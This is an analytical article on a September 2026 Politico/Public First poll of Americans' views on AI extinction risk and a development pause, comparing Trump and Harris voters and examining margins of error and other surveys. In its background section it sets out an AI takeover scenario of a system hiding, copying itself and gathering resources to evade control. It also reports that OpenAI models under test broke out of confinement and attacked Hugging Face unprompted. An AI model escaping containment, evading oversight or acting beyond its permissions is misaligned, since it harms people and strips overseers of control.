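# Republican and Democratic views of AI extinction risk in the September 2026 Politico/Public First poll

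## The poll and the week in which it was taken

On September 16, 2026, the American political news organization Politico published a poll on whether advanced artificial intelligence might destroy humanity and whether its development should be paused. Majorities of both Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, but the two groups differed somewhat more on the pause. Laidlaw (2026), in *Poll*, a piece for the conservative outlet The Blaze, wrote that both political sides share the same fear but do not agree on what to do about it. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, written for the technology site Futurism, reached much the same conclusion. If they are right, politicians who want limits on AI can find worried voters in both parties but will struggle to find a policy that suits them all.

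The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online from September 13 to 15. The stated margin of error was 2.2 percentage points, and wider for subgroups, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), a wire report from the Turkish agency Anadolu. Public First is based in London, has an office in Washington, and polls regularly for Politico in the United States and Britain.

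The firm appears to have no connection with Public First Action, an American nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and has different founders, a different base and a different legal form. The shared name could lead readers to link the poll to Anthropic, the AI company whose staff and chief executive issued many of that week's warnings. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given the nonprofit $20 million by April.

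### What "destroying humanity" means

Strictly, the phrase means that everyone dies. Researchers often widen it to include outcomes about as bad, and the wording affects the answers people give. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 10 percent when the question mentioned humans losing control of advanced AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

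Politico's poll used words instead of that survey's percentages, with answers ranging from "almost certain" through "significant" and "moderate" to very small or no risk. In Anadolu's paraphrase, AI would "eventually" destroy humanity, which sets no deadline. One person who chose "moderate" may therefore have meant a one-in-twenty chance over several centuries, and another a one-in-three chance by 2040. Both are counted equally in the total for "at least moderate risk", which combines the top three answers.

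The argument that AI could cause human extinction starts with companies' efforts to build systems that outperform people at almost everything, including building AI, so that each generation of systems can speed up the next. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this process had started across the industry around the summer and could outrun developers' ability to understand and control what they make. Nobody has a reliable way to give such a system the goals its makers intend. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Human control would get in the way of nearly anything a capable system with the wrong goals might pursue, and the system could evade that control by hiding, copying itself and gathering resources. If it were also better than people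 at hacking and science, it could overpower people and cause their deaths, either as a means to its goals or as a side effect of pursuing them. Developers who accept this argument keep building partly because they expect a less careful rival to take their place if they stop.

The events of summer 2026 support the early steps of this argument much better than the last ones. In July, OpenAI models under test broke out of their confined environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, without being asked to. Amodei grants that the attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. He fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision) could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be terrible, but still far short of extinction. Whether AI could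 go on to cause extinction depends on how capable it becomes and how much people could do to stop it, and informed people disagree widely about both. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks the risks are overblown.

### September 8 to 16, 2026

Warnings about AI had been increasing for months before the poll. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

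On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving the industry. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC7 Los Angeles, reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

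Researchers had quit AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time people who still worked at the company agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Both were giving personal judgments, and no agreed method exists for calculating such a number, but a company's own safety staff rarely say this about its product. Nolan reports that on the same Tuesday OpenAI told journalists it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

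Amodei's essay appeared on Saturday, September 12. It asked AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, and set out three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

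Amodei also wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". According to Anadolu, the poll's second question gave respondents a choice between pausing AI development because AI is already "good enough" and continuing it for its benefits. Amodei's position lies between the two, so a respondent persuaded by the essay could reasonably have chosen either.

Competitors expressed support the same day, Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed on the need to slow down and said he would commit to similar outside oversight, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. Public First started interviewing the next day.

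President Trump responded on Monday, September 14, with a post calling the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX". He wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers pleased only China, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. The quotations come from ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), another Associated Press story. The same day, Trump telephoned Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles, and assured the audience over the speaker that robots would not be taking over.

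In the Axios report *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) describes Trump's posts as a sharp escalation of a long-standing position. Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and grouped it with the Russia investigation and climate change. His AI adviser David Sacks and Sacks's podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the alarm was a coordinated operation tied to the election season.

The posts went up on the second of the poll's three days, so the published figure for Trump voters combines answers given before and after Trump called the fear a hoax. This would hide part of any effect the posts had. If half of Trump voters answered after the posts, and the posts cut concern in that half by ten points, the figure for all Trump voters would fall by only five. Many people will also have answered without having seen the posts. Trump voters were also hearing an opposing view from Musk, who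 had spent heavily to get Trump elected in 2024 and was now backing the slowdown. The poll is therefore weak evidence about party cues, the signals leaders send about what their supporters should think.

The poll is weak evidence of what Americans think in an ordinary week. The heads of three AI companies had just called for a slowdown, days after a safety lead at one of them had talked about all humans dying. Coverage of these statements probably raised the number of people who saw a risk, but a single poll has no baseline for measuring the increase.

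### How far 2,064 answers can be trusted

A poll uses a small sample to estimate the views of a population, here more than 260 million adults. The mathematics is simplest when the sample is chosen purely at random. Some survey organizations come close to this, such as NORC at the University of Chicago, which polls with the Associated Press. NORC draws home addresses at random, recruits residents into a standing panel, and surveys them. In an opt-in panel, people sign up to take online surveys, usually for small rewards, and the pollster picks from those who signed up. This method is quick and cheap. Politico's poll completed two thousand online interviews in three days, which suggests that it used an opt-in panel, although the wire report says only that the poll was online.

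Nobody knows how survey volunteers differ from everyone else. They may spend more time online and so have seen more of the week's AI news. To collect the reward, a few click through the questions without reading them, which inflates the share for any answer that few people would sincerely give.

Pollsters correct what they can by weighting, which means counting some respondents more heavily than others until the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Suppose college graduates make up half of a sample but 35 percent of the population. Each graduate then counts as 0.7 of a person and everyone else as 1.3. Uneven weights make the result less precise because it depends more on fewer people. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In this example, 2,064 respondents provide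 about as much information as 1,890 equally weighted ones. Weighting on many traits at once usually reduces the effective sample size a good deal more. Weighting also corrects only for traits that the pollster measures. If anxious people are more likely to join a panel than calm people of the same age and education, weighting by age and education won't remove the resulting error.

The margin of error describes how far chance in drawing the sample would usually move a result. For a share *p* among *n* people drawn at random, the usual formula is

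1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

and about 95 samples in 100 will land within that distance of the truth. With *p* at one half, where the margin is widest, and *n* at 2,064, it comes to 2.16 points. That rounds to exactly the figure reported for the Politico poll, so the stated margin seems to make no allowance for weighting. If weighting had cut the effective sample by a third, the margin would be about 2.6 points. The formula also assumes a random draw. For an opt-in panel it gives at best a rough lower bound on the likely error, and it says nothing about slanted wording or inattentive respondents.

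Smaller groups have wider margins of error. If the poll reached 700 Trump voters and 700 Harris voters, a plausible split for a sample this size, each group's figure would have a margin of about 3.7 points. The percentage-point gap between the two groups on the same answer would have a margin of about 5.2 points before any allowance for weighting, because both figures can be off. If the interviews were also split into those before and after Trump's posts, with 350 Trump voters in each set, a shift of less than about seven points among them could easily be chance. People who answer a survey on its first day may also differ from those who answer on its last.

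### Trump voters are not quite the same people as Republicans

Politico's poll sorted people by their 2024 presidential vote. Many other surveys sort them by party identification, meaning whether they call themselves a Republican, a Democrat or an independent. The groups overlap heavily, but an independent who voted for Trump counts as a Trump voter in Politico's poll and as an independent in those surveys. Americans who did not vote in 2024, about a third of those eligible, belong to neither voter group and affect only the figure for all adults.

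Party identification can also change after an election, unlike a past vote, although some people misremember or misreport how they voted or whether they voted. Someone who backed Trump in 2024 and has since soured on him still counts as a Trump voter in later polls but may no longer call himself a Republican. Trump voters in September 2026 therefore probably included more people willing to disagree with the president than self-described Republicans did, so party gaps by vote would likely be somewhat smaller than gaps by party identification. Laidlaw calls the poll's two groups Republicans and Democrats, as much of the press does. This is harmless within one poll but causes problems when someone compares Politico's figures with a survey that asked about party, because a difference between the two may come only from how respondents were grouped.

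## How Trump voters and Harris voters answered

In Politico's poll, 70 percent of Harris voters and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune. Among all adults polled, the share was 63 percent: 17 percent said it was "almost certain", 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. Another 15 percent saw a very small risk, 7 percent saw none and 15 percent were unsure, according to an Urdu-language report from Pakistan's Express News, *63 فیصد امریکی سمجھتے ہیں کہ اے آئی انسانیت کے ختم کرسکتی* (2026).

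Respondents favored pausing AI development over continuing it by 48 to 31 percent. Harris voters favored a pause by 58 to 28 and Trump voters by 44 to 40, Landymore reports. The table gives all the figures in percent. A dash marks a number missing from press accounts, and the row for people who chose neither answer was calculated by subtraction.

| Answer | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters | Party gap |
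|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17 | – | – | about 0 |
| Significant risk | 20 | – | – | – |
| Moderate risk | 26 | – | – | – |
| **At least moderate risk** | **63** | **70** | **60** | **10** |
| Very small risk | 15 | – | – | – |
| No risk | 7 | – | – | – |
| Unsure | 15 | – | – | – |
| **Pause development** | **48** | **58** | **44** | **14** |
| **Continue development** | **31** | **28** | **40** | **12** |
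| Neither pause nor continue | 21 | 14 | 16 | 2 |
| Accept the US falling behind for safer AI | 43 | – | – | – |
| Take the risk to keep the US ahead | 37 | – | – | – |
| AI leaders' warnings are sincere | about 50 | – | – | – |
| AI leaders' warnings are marketing | 26 | – | – | – |

Landymore describes an even split between Harris and Trump voters among those who answered "almost certain". If about 17 percent of each group gave that answer, then 53 percent of Harris voters and 43 percent of Trump voters would have chosen one of the two milder answers, "significant" or "moderate", which would account for the whole 10-point gap between the groups. According to Laidlaw, "moderate" was the most common answer in both groups.

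Careless respondents may account for some of the similarity between the two groups at the top. People who click at random do so whatever their politics, which makes the two groups' figures more alike. But they can't account for most of the similarity, because with six possible answers, half the sample would have to click at random to produce even half of the 17 percent.

Politico ran a second article on the same poll, about competition with China. In *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, a short item for the news site Political Wire, Goddard (2026) quotes the article's main finding that Americans see serious risks in the most advanced AI, but many, particularly Trump voters, also want to stay ahead of other countries. Russia's state news agency, Sputnik, reports in the Chinese-language *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) that 43 percent would accept the United States falling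 behind in AI if that made the systems safer, while 37 percent would take the risk for the sake of American leadership. Sputnik's figures for the other questions match Anadolu's.

The cautious answer led by 17 points when the question was about a pause and by 6 when it mentioned the country falling behind. The two questions also differ in other ways, so the drop is at best a rough guide to how much fear of falling behind matters. Neither account gives percentages for Trump voters on the second question. On the pause, the cautious answer's lead was 13 points smaller among Trump voters than among all adults. If the gap were the same on the second question, Trump voters would favor taking the risk by about 7 points.

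The poll also asked about the AI executives who had spent the week warning the public. About half of respondents thought the executives believed what they were saying, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products look more powerful or important. Since 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk, at least one in eight respondents saw such a risk but did not say the executives believed their own warnings.

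### How the press described the results

Laidlaw's article in The Blaze calls the two groups of voters Republicans and Democrats, and also "right-wingers and leftists", though a 2024 vote doesn't measure ideology. Read strictly, the headline means that the people who see a danger don't agree on what to do about it. Nobody has reported how those people answered the pause question.

In Futurism, Landymore reports "only slight variation" between the two groups of voters on risk and "more divergence" on a pause, and concludes that Americans largely agree about the threat but are split on how to tackle it. The gaps are 10 points on risk and 14 points on a pause. The article's headline describes most Americans as "terrified", but the poll asked how large the risk was, not how people felt about it, and a person can call a risk moderate without being terrified.

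Landymore also writes that the public is by and large "buying what AI leaders are saying", then cites the 48 percent who want a pause. That figure is weak support for the claim, because a pause goes further than anything Amodei asked for and 48 percent is not a majority.

The Anadolu report in The Express Tribune finds concern across political, gender and age groups, then lists the numbers without contrasting fear and remedy. This is the safest treatment of the three. However, it rounds 63 percent up to "about two-thirds" and describes the second question as showing more support for "slowing" AI development. The poll offered a pause as the answer, and many people who would slow AI down would not stop it.

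Only Express News describes Trump's supporters as divided, 44 to 40. Goddard's headline says that fear of China is driving polarization over AI regulation, but the reported figures don't support that claim. The reported questions cover a pause and the race with other countries, not regulation, and no reported figure shows why people answered as they did.

### Whether chance could explain the gaps

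The sampling error depends on how many Trump voters and Harris voters were in the sample, which press accounts do not give. Their numbers can be estimated from another online poll, a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 368 Trump voters, 394 Harris voters and 245 people who had backed someone else or not voted. The same proportions in a sample of 2,064 would give about 750 Trump voters and 810 Harris voters. Those numbers are probably too high, because a sample of likely voters leaves out many of the people who stayed home in 2024. The official count gives a lower estimate of about 600 of each, since Trump received about 77 million votes and Harris about 75 million in a country of more than 260 million adults. That is probably too low, because some people say they voted when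 they did not. A reasonable assumption is 700 in each group, which falls between these estimates.

The gap on risk between Harris voters (70 percent) and Trump voters (60 percent) is 10 points, with a 95 percent margin of error of 5.0 points, so the true gap probably lies between 5 and 15 points. To calculate that margin, first drop the 1.96 from the margin-of-error formula to get each group's standard error, which is 1.73 points for Harris voters and 1.85 points for Trump voters. Because the groups are separate, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 2.54 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 5.0. The same steps for the pause, with 58 and 44 percent, give a gap of 14 points with a margin of 5.2.

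Chance alone is unlikely to explain either gap. But the contrast that Landymore and Laidlaw draw depends on one gap being larger than the other, and that difference is only 4 points. If different people had answered the two questions, the difference would have a margin of about 7.2 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anything from a pause gap 3 points smaller than the risk gap to one 11 points larger. The margin is probably narrower because the same people answered both questions. Someone who sees a high risk is more likely to want a pause, so a sample with too many worried Trump voters will tend to overstate both of their figures, and part of the error cancels out when one gap is subtracted from the other. With a correlation of 0.3 between the two answers, the margin falls to about 6 points. If the two gaps were equal among all voters, samples of this size would still show a difference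 of at least 4 points in either direction about a fifth to a quarter of the time.

The Trump voters' 4-point lead for a pause needs a different formula, because the two shares come from the same people and a person who picks one answer cannot pick the other. For shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ the margin is

1.96 × √((*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²)/*n*)

Among Trump voters, 44 percent favored a pause and 40 percent opposed one. With a sample of 700, the margin of error on that 4-point lead is 6.8 points. Trump voters may therefore favor a pause by about 11 points or oppose one by about 3, so the poll doesn't show which side is ahead. Among Harris voters, the lead is 30 points with a margin of error of 6.5, so the leading side is clear.

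All these margins are too narrow because they don't account for differences in how much each respondent's answers were weighted. Weights can vary widely. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults from opt-in panels, they ranged from 0.13 to 2.36, so the most heavily weighted respondent counted about 18 times as much as the least.

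Statisticians summarize this loss of precision as a design effect, the factor by which weighting and other features of the sample increase the variance of a result, compared with a simple random sample of the same size. The margin of error grows by the square root of that factor. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, reported a design effect of 1.68 for a survey of 1,330 adults about AI. The formula for a simple random sample gives that survey a margin of 2.7 points, but the center reported 3.5. Weighting also widens the margins for subgroups. AP-NORC (2026) gave margins of 5.9 points for 412 Republicans and 5.8 points for 486 Democrats in its May poll, so a party gap there needs to exceed about 8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

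Public First's design effect for the September poll may have been smaller than Annenberg's. In an August survey of British adults for Politico (Walkden 2026, *New Polling for POLITICO*), the firm weighted by region, social grade (a British classification based on occupation), and age and gender together. Weighting on so few traits usually keeps the weights fairly even. If the firm weighted its American sample more heavily, a design effect like Annenberg's is a reasonable guess. The table shows how that design effect would change the margins of error, in percentage points.

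| Comparison | Result | Margin, equal weights | Margin, design effect 1.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party gap, at least moderate risk | 10 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Party gap, pause | 14 | 5.2 | 6.7 |
| Party gap, continue | 12 | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| Pause gap minus risk gap | 4 | 6 to 7 | 8 to 9 |
| Harris voters, pause minus continue | 30 | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| Trump voters, pause minus continue | 4 | 6.8 | 8.8 |

The main findings hold even with the wider margins. Harris voters were more worried than Trump voters and more supportive of a pause. The 60 percent of Trump voters who saw at least a moderate risk are still a majority, since the wider margin for that figure is under 5 points.

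### Same fear, different remedy?

Trump and Harris voters gave fairly similar answers about AI extinction risk in the September 2026 Politico/Public First poll. Majorities of both groups saw at least a moderate risk, and the most alarmed people seem to be about equally common in each. However, 40 percent of Trump voters saw little or no risk or were unsure, compared with 30 percent of Harris voters. This gap is not a fixed feature of the two parties, since a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Business Insider found a 10-point gap in the opposite direction.

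A pause was the more common choice of remedy in both groups, but Harris voters preferred it by about two to one, while Trump voters were almost evenly split. "Don't agree on what to do" therefore describes the division among Trump voters better than the difference between Trump voters and Harris voters.

The size of the contrast also depends on which answers one compares. The party gap on the remedy is 14 points in the share choosing a pause and 12 in the share choosing to continue, compared with 10 points on risk. Comparing the two groups' leads for a pause, 30 points and 4 points, gives a gap of 26. That method inflates any gap, because a voter who moves from one side to the other counts twice. It would roughly double the gap on risk too, to about 20 points, if equal shares of both groups were unsure. Counting only "almost certain" answers as fear would leave no party gap on risk and make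 the contrast with the remedy look stark.

A more serious problem with comparing 10 and 14 is that people who see less danger have less reason to stop AI development, so the gap on risk should by itself produce some of the gap on a pause. Finding out whether the two groups want different remedies for the same fear requires comparing Trump voters and Harris voters who are equally worried. The published figures don't allow this directly, but they do limit the possibilities.

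Suppose that in both groups, people who saw at least a moderate risk were 40 points more likely than everyone else to choose a pause. The 10-point gap in perceived risk would then explain 4 points of the 14-point gap on a pause (40 percent of 10), leaving 10 points unexplained. The margin of error on those 10 points is about 5 points, or about 6 with the heavier weighting. Trump voters would therefore be less willing to pause than equally worried Harris voters, and chance would probably not explain the difference. At most, if every worried voter chose a pause and nobody else did, the gap in perceived risk would explain 10 of the 14 points, and the remaining 4 would be well within sampling error.

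This comparison gives some support to the "different remedy" reading, more than the raw difference between the gaps does. Trump voters' stronger wish to stay ahead of other countries is an obvious possible explanation. They may also trust the technology more, or dislike the kind of government power needed to enforce a pause. The poll cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### How many worried voters chose a pause

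The same assumption gives a rough answer to the question in The Blaze's headline. If worried people were 40 points more likely to choose a pause, about 70 percent of worried Harris voters and 60 percent of worried Trump voters chose one, compared with about 30 and 20 percent of the rest. With a 20-point gap, the estimates are 64 percent of worried Harris voters and 52 percent of worried Trump voters. With a 60-point gap, they are 76 and 68 percent. In each case, most worried voters in both groups would have chosen the same remedy, a pause.

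The link between worry and wanting a pause could be weaker than that. Some people may want a pause for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as jobs, electricity prices or a feeling that today's chatbots do enough already. The pause option described AI as already "good enough", which gave people a reason to choose it other than extinction. Others may think the danger is real but that a pause would only give China the lead. If worry made no difference, 44 percent of worried Trump voters would have chosen a pause, the same share as among Trump voters overall.

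Voters who saw at least a moderate risk must have disagreed about a pause in both groups. Sixty percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk and 44 percent chose a pause, so at least 16 percent saw the risk but did not choose a pause. That is more than a quarter of the Trump voters who saw the risk. For Harris voters, the minimum is 12 percent, or about one in six of those who saw the risk.

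The lower limits are very loose. If worry and support for a pause overlapped as little as the totals allow, only 7 percent of worried Trump voters and 40 percent of worried Harris voters would have chosen a pause. That pattern is unlikely, but the published totals alone don't rule it out.

One more table would settle the matter by showing how people who saw at least a moderate risk answered the pause question, split by 2024 vote. Public First has released full tables for Politico polls before, including one on tariffs (Walkden, 2025, *New Polling for Politico on Tariffs*). Standard tables split answers to each question by traits such as age and past vote, but often don't split them by answers to another opinion question.

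*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) shows how much such a table can add. It reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, in which 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct and 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. From those totals alone, anywhere from none to all of the 6 percent could have expected extinction. Combining the two answers showed that 25 percent of voters expected extinction but did not name AI as a top issue, so only about 2 percent both expected extinction and named AI.

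### People who backed neither candidate

About a third of Politico's sample probably voted for neither Trump nor Harris. They include supporters of other candidates, people who stayed home, and people who were too young or were not citizens in 2024. Press accounts don't report their answers, but the figure for all adults is an average of the three groups, weighted by size, so the missing group's answer follows from the rest:

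(overall figure − Trump share × Trump figure − Harris share × Harris figure) ÷ remaining share

With 700 people in each group, Trump voters and Harris voters each make up 33.9 percent of the sample, and everyone else makes up 32.2 percent. The formula gives about 59 percent who saw at least a moderate risk. About 42 percent chose a pause and 25 percent chose to continue, leaving a third who chose neither.

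These estimates depend on the assumed group sizes. With 600 people in each voter group, they become 60 percent for risk, 44 percent for a pause and 27 percent for continuing. With the proportions from AIPI's poll, they are 56, 38 and 22 percent. Rounding in the published percentages could move any of them by another two or three points, and sampling error could move them by more.

People who were in neither group were about as likely as Trump voters to see a risk and to want a pause, but many of them took no side on the pause. Among those who did choose between pausing and continuing, about 63 percent chose a pause, whichever of the three group sizes one assumes. The equivalent shares were 67 percent for Harris voters and 52 percent for Trump voters, so those who took a side were much closer to Harris voters on this question.

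## Other national surveys in September and October 2026

Pollsters who surveyed Americans in the four weeks after Politico's poll also found widespread worry about AI, with more among Democrats than Republicans. Most of the party gaps they measured were wider than Politico's. When respondents could choose between slowing and stopping AI development, most of those who wanted restraint chose slowing.

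### How the pollsters found their respondents

Three of the surveys selected participants at random. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from NORC's standing panel, online and by telephone, from September 24 to 28 (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error was 2.9 points for all adults. It was 4.7 points for the 669 Republicans and 4.3 for the 1,066 Democrats, counting independents who lean toward a party as members of it (AP-NORC 2026).

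ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from October 9 to 13 through a similar panel, with a margin of error of 2 points (ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 2026). Quinnipiac University published a poll of about 1,200 adults on September 30. Quinnipiac polls by telephone, and for a July survey its live interviewers called randomly generated landline and cell phone numbers (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

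Other pollsters relied on people who had volunteered to take surveys. The Economist and the polling firm YouGov ran a survey from September 18 to 21, using what YouGov (2026) describes as an opt-in panel. CBS News published an AI poll on September 18 and had used YouGov for an earlier AI poll in May (CBS News, 2026). *Trump and AI* (2026), an unsigned one-page release, covers 1,007 likely voters who answered through web panels on September 15 and 16, as Politico's interviews were ending.

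### How many people were worried

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Another 14 percent were not so concerned, and 11 percent were not concerned at all.

That total is 10 points higher than the 63 percent in Politico's poll who saw at least a moderate risk, but Quinnipiac's wording is easier to agree with. A sensible person can be "concerned" about a one-in-a-hundred chance that everyone dies. "Could potentially threaten" is also a weaker claim than "destroy", since a threat may never be realized. Some of the 15 percent who told Politico's pollsters that the risk was very small would probably have told Quinnipiac that they were somewhat concerned. Adding all 15 percent to the 63 percent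 gives 78 percent who saw any risk, and Quinnipiac's figure falls between those two totals.

How the two polls handled unsure respondents may also matter. In Politico's online poll, 15 percent were unsure, while only about 2 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Online polls often list "don't know" as a choice, whereas telephone interviewers usually record it only when someone volunteers it. Telephone respondents without a firm view may therefore feel they have to pick a listed answer, and "somewhat concerned" is an easy choice.

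The polls agree much more closely on strong worry. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38 percent were very concerned, and in Politico's, 37 percent called the risk significant or almost certain. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. The three pollsters used different wording and methods, but all found that roughly a third to two-fifths of adults saw a serious danger.

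The ABC interviews began more than three weeks after Politico's ended, so strong worry continued after the news of mid-September. No other poll repeated Politico's exact question, and the differences in wording could hide a rise or fall of several points. General opinion of AI seems to have changed little. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

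Extinction was also the least common of the five worries that ABC reported. Seventy-three percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, and 54 percent that economic inequality would grow. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story about the AP-NORC poll, includes an interview with Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota. He said his main concern was losing jobs to AI, including his own, and then mentioned the killer robots of the *Terminator* films.

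Worry about human survival also does not always mean worry about AI escaping human control. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The two results are compatible, because Quinnipiac made people choose between two dangers that many of them probably take seriously. Harming people also requires far less than causing extinction, and the summer's hacking incident had already given people an example of AI systems acting without instructions.

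### Party differences on the danger

ABC's question about extinction is the closest match to Politico's. ABC News reports that 40 percent of Democrats, 34 percent of independents and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk. The gap between Democrats and Republicans is 16 points, compared with 10 points between Harris voters and Trump voters in Politico's poll. If ABC's sample included about 700 people from each party, the gap has a margin of error of about 5 points. The margin would be about 7 points if ABC asked only half the sample, as it did for several questions.

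Politico's 60 percent of Trump voters includes people who see a moderate risk, while ABC's 24 percent of Republicans includes only those who see a high one. One can compare the two surveys more fairly by assuming that opinions about the danger follow a bell curve in each party, with the same width in both. Using "moderate" or "high" as the cutoff then changes the percentages but not the distance between the two curves. Politico's figures, 70 percent of Harris voters and 60 percent of Trump voters, put the average Harris voter 0.27 standard deviations above the average Trump voter (a standard deviation is the usual measure of a curve's width). ABC's figures, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans, put the average Democrat 0.45 standard deviations above the average Republican. The difference between those distances is 0.18, with a margin of error of about 0.2, so the two surveys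 don't clearly disagree.

The same assumption makes another of Politico's results look odd. If the curves were 0.27 apart and 17 percent of people called extinction "almost certain", about 21 percent of Harris voters and 14 percent of Trump voters should have given that answer, but press accounts describe an even split. Chance and careless clicking could account for some of the missing 7-point gap. It is also possible that a small group in each party expects catastrophe for reasons that have little to do with politics.

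YouGov's survey is some evidence against an even party split among the most worried. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is the widest in any survey that asked about danger in general terms. However, "AI risks" covers job losses, surveillance and much else, and the parties differ more on some of these than on extinction. In ABC's survey, the gap on economic inequality was 30 points, with 66 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans seeing a high risk. The gap on losing the ability to make decisions was 13 points, slightly narrower than the gap on extinction.

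Quinnipiac's overall figure also makes it very likely that most Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about human survival. If Republicans made up 28 percent of its respondents, a plausible share when pollsters count leaners as independents, fewer than half of them could have been concerned only if at least 82 percent of everyone else was. Republicans would then have been at least 32 points below everyone else, whereas the difference between the two groups on ABC's extinction question was about 12 points. Similarly, a majority of Trump voters told Politico's pollsters that they saw at least a moderate risk.

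The party gaps were wider than in Politico's poll, possibly because the other surveys grouped people by party identification, which probably gives wider gaps than grouping them by 2024 vote. Timing may also have contributed. Most of the other interviews took place after Trump had called the fear a hoax, and by October Republicans had had a month to hear it. ABC notes that by then he had also met AI executives at the White House and said that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Because the surveys asked different questions, comparing them can't separate the effect of his words from the effect of grouping people differently.

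### What people wanted done

Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The other 23 percent chose another option or gave no answer. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

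Politico's pollsters offered no option between a pause and continued development, so people who wanted a slowdown had to choose one of those or neither. If everyone who told Quinnipiac "stop" would also have chosen Politico's pause, they would account for 30 of the 48 percent who chose it. The other 18 points, more than a third of the support for a pause, would have to come from people who preferred a slowdown.

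This estimate is rough because the polls' strict options also differed. Quinnipiac's stop was temporary and depended on a safety check, which makes it easier to accept than an open-ended halt. Politico's description of AI as already "good enough" could have drawn some people to a pause and put off others, such as those who want better medical AI. Still, a two-way question makes opinion look more divided than it is because it leaves out the middle option. The Trump voters who split 44 to 40 on a pause probably included many on both sides who would have accepted a slowdown.

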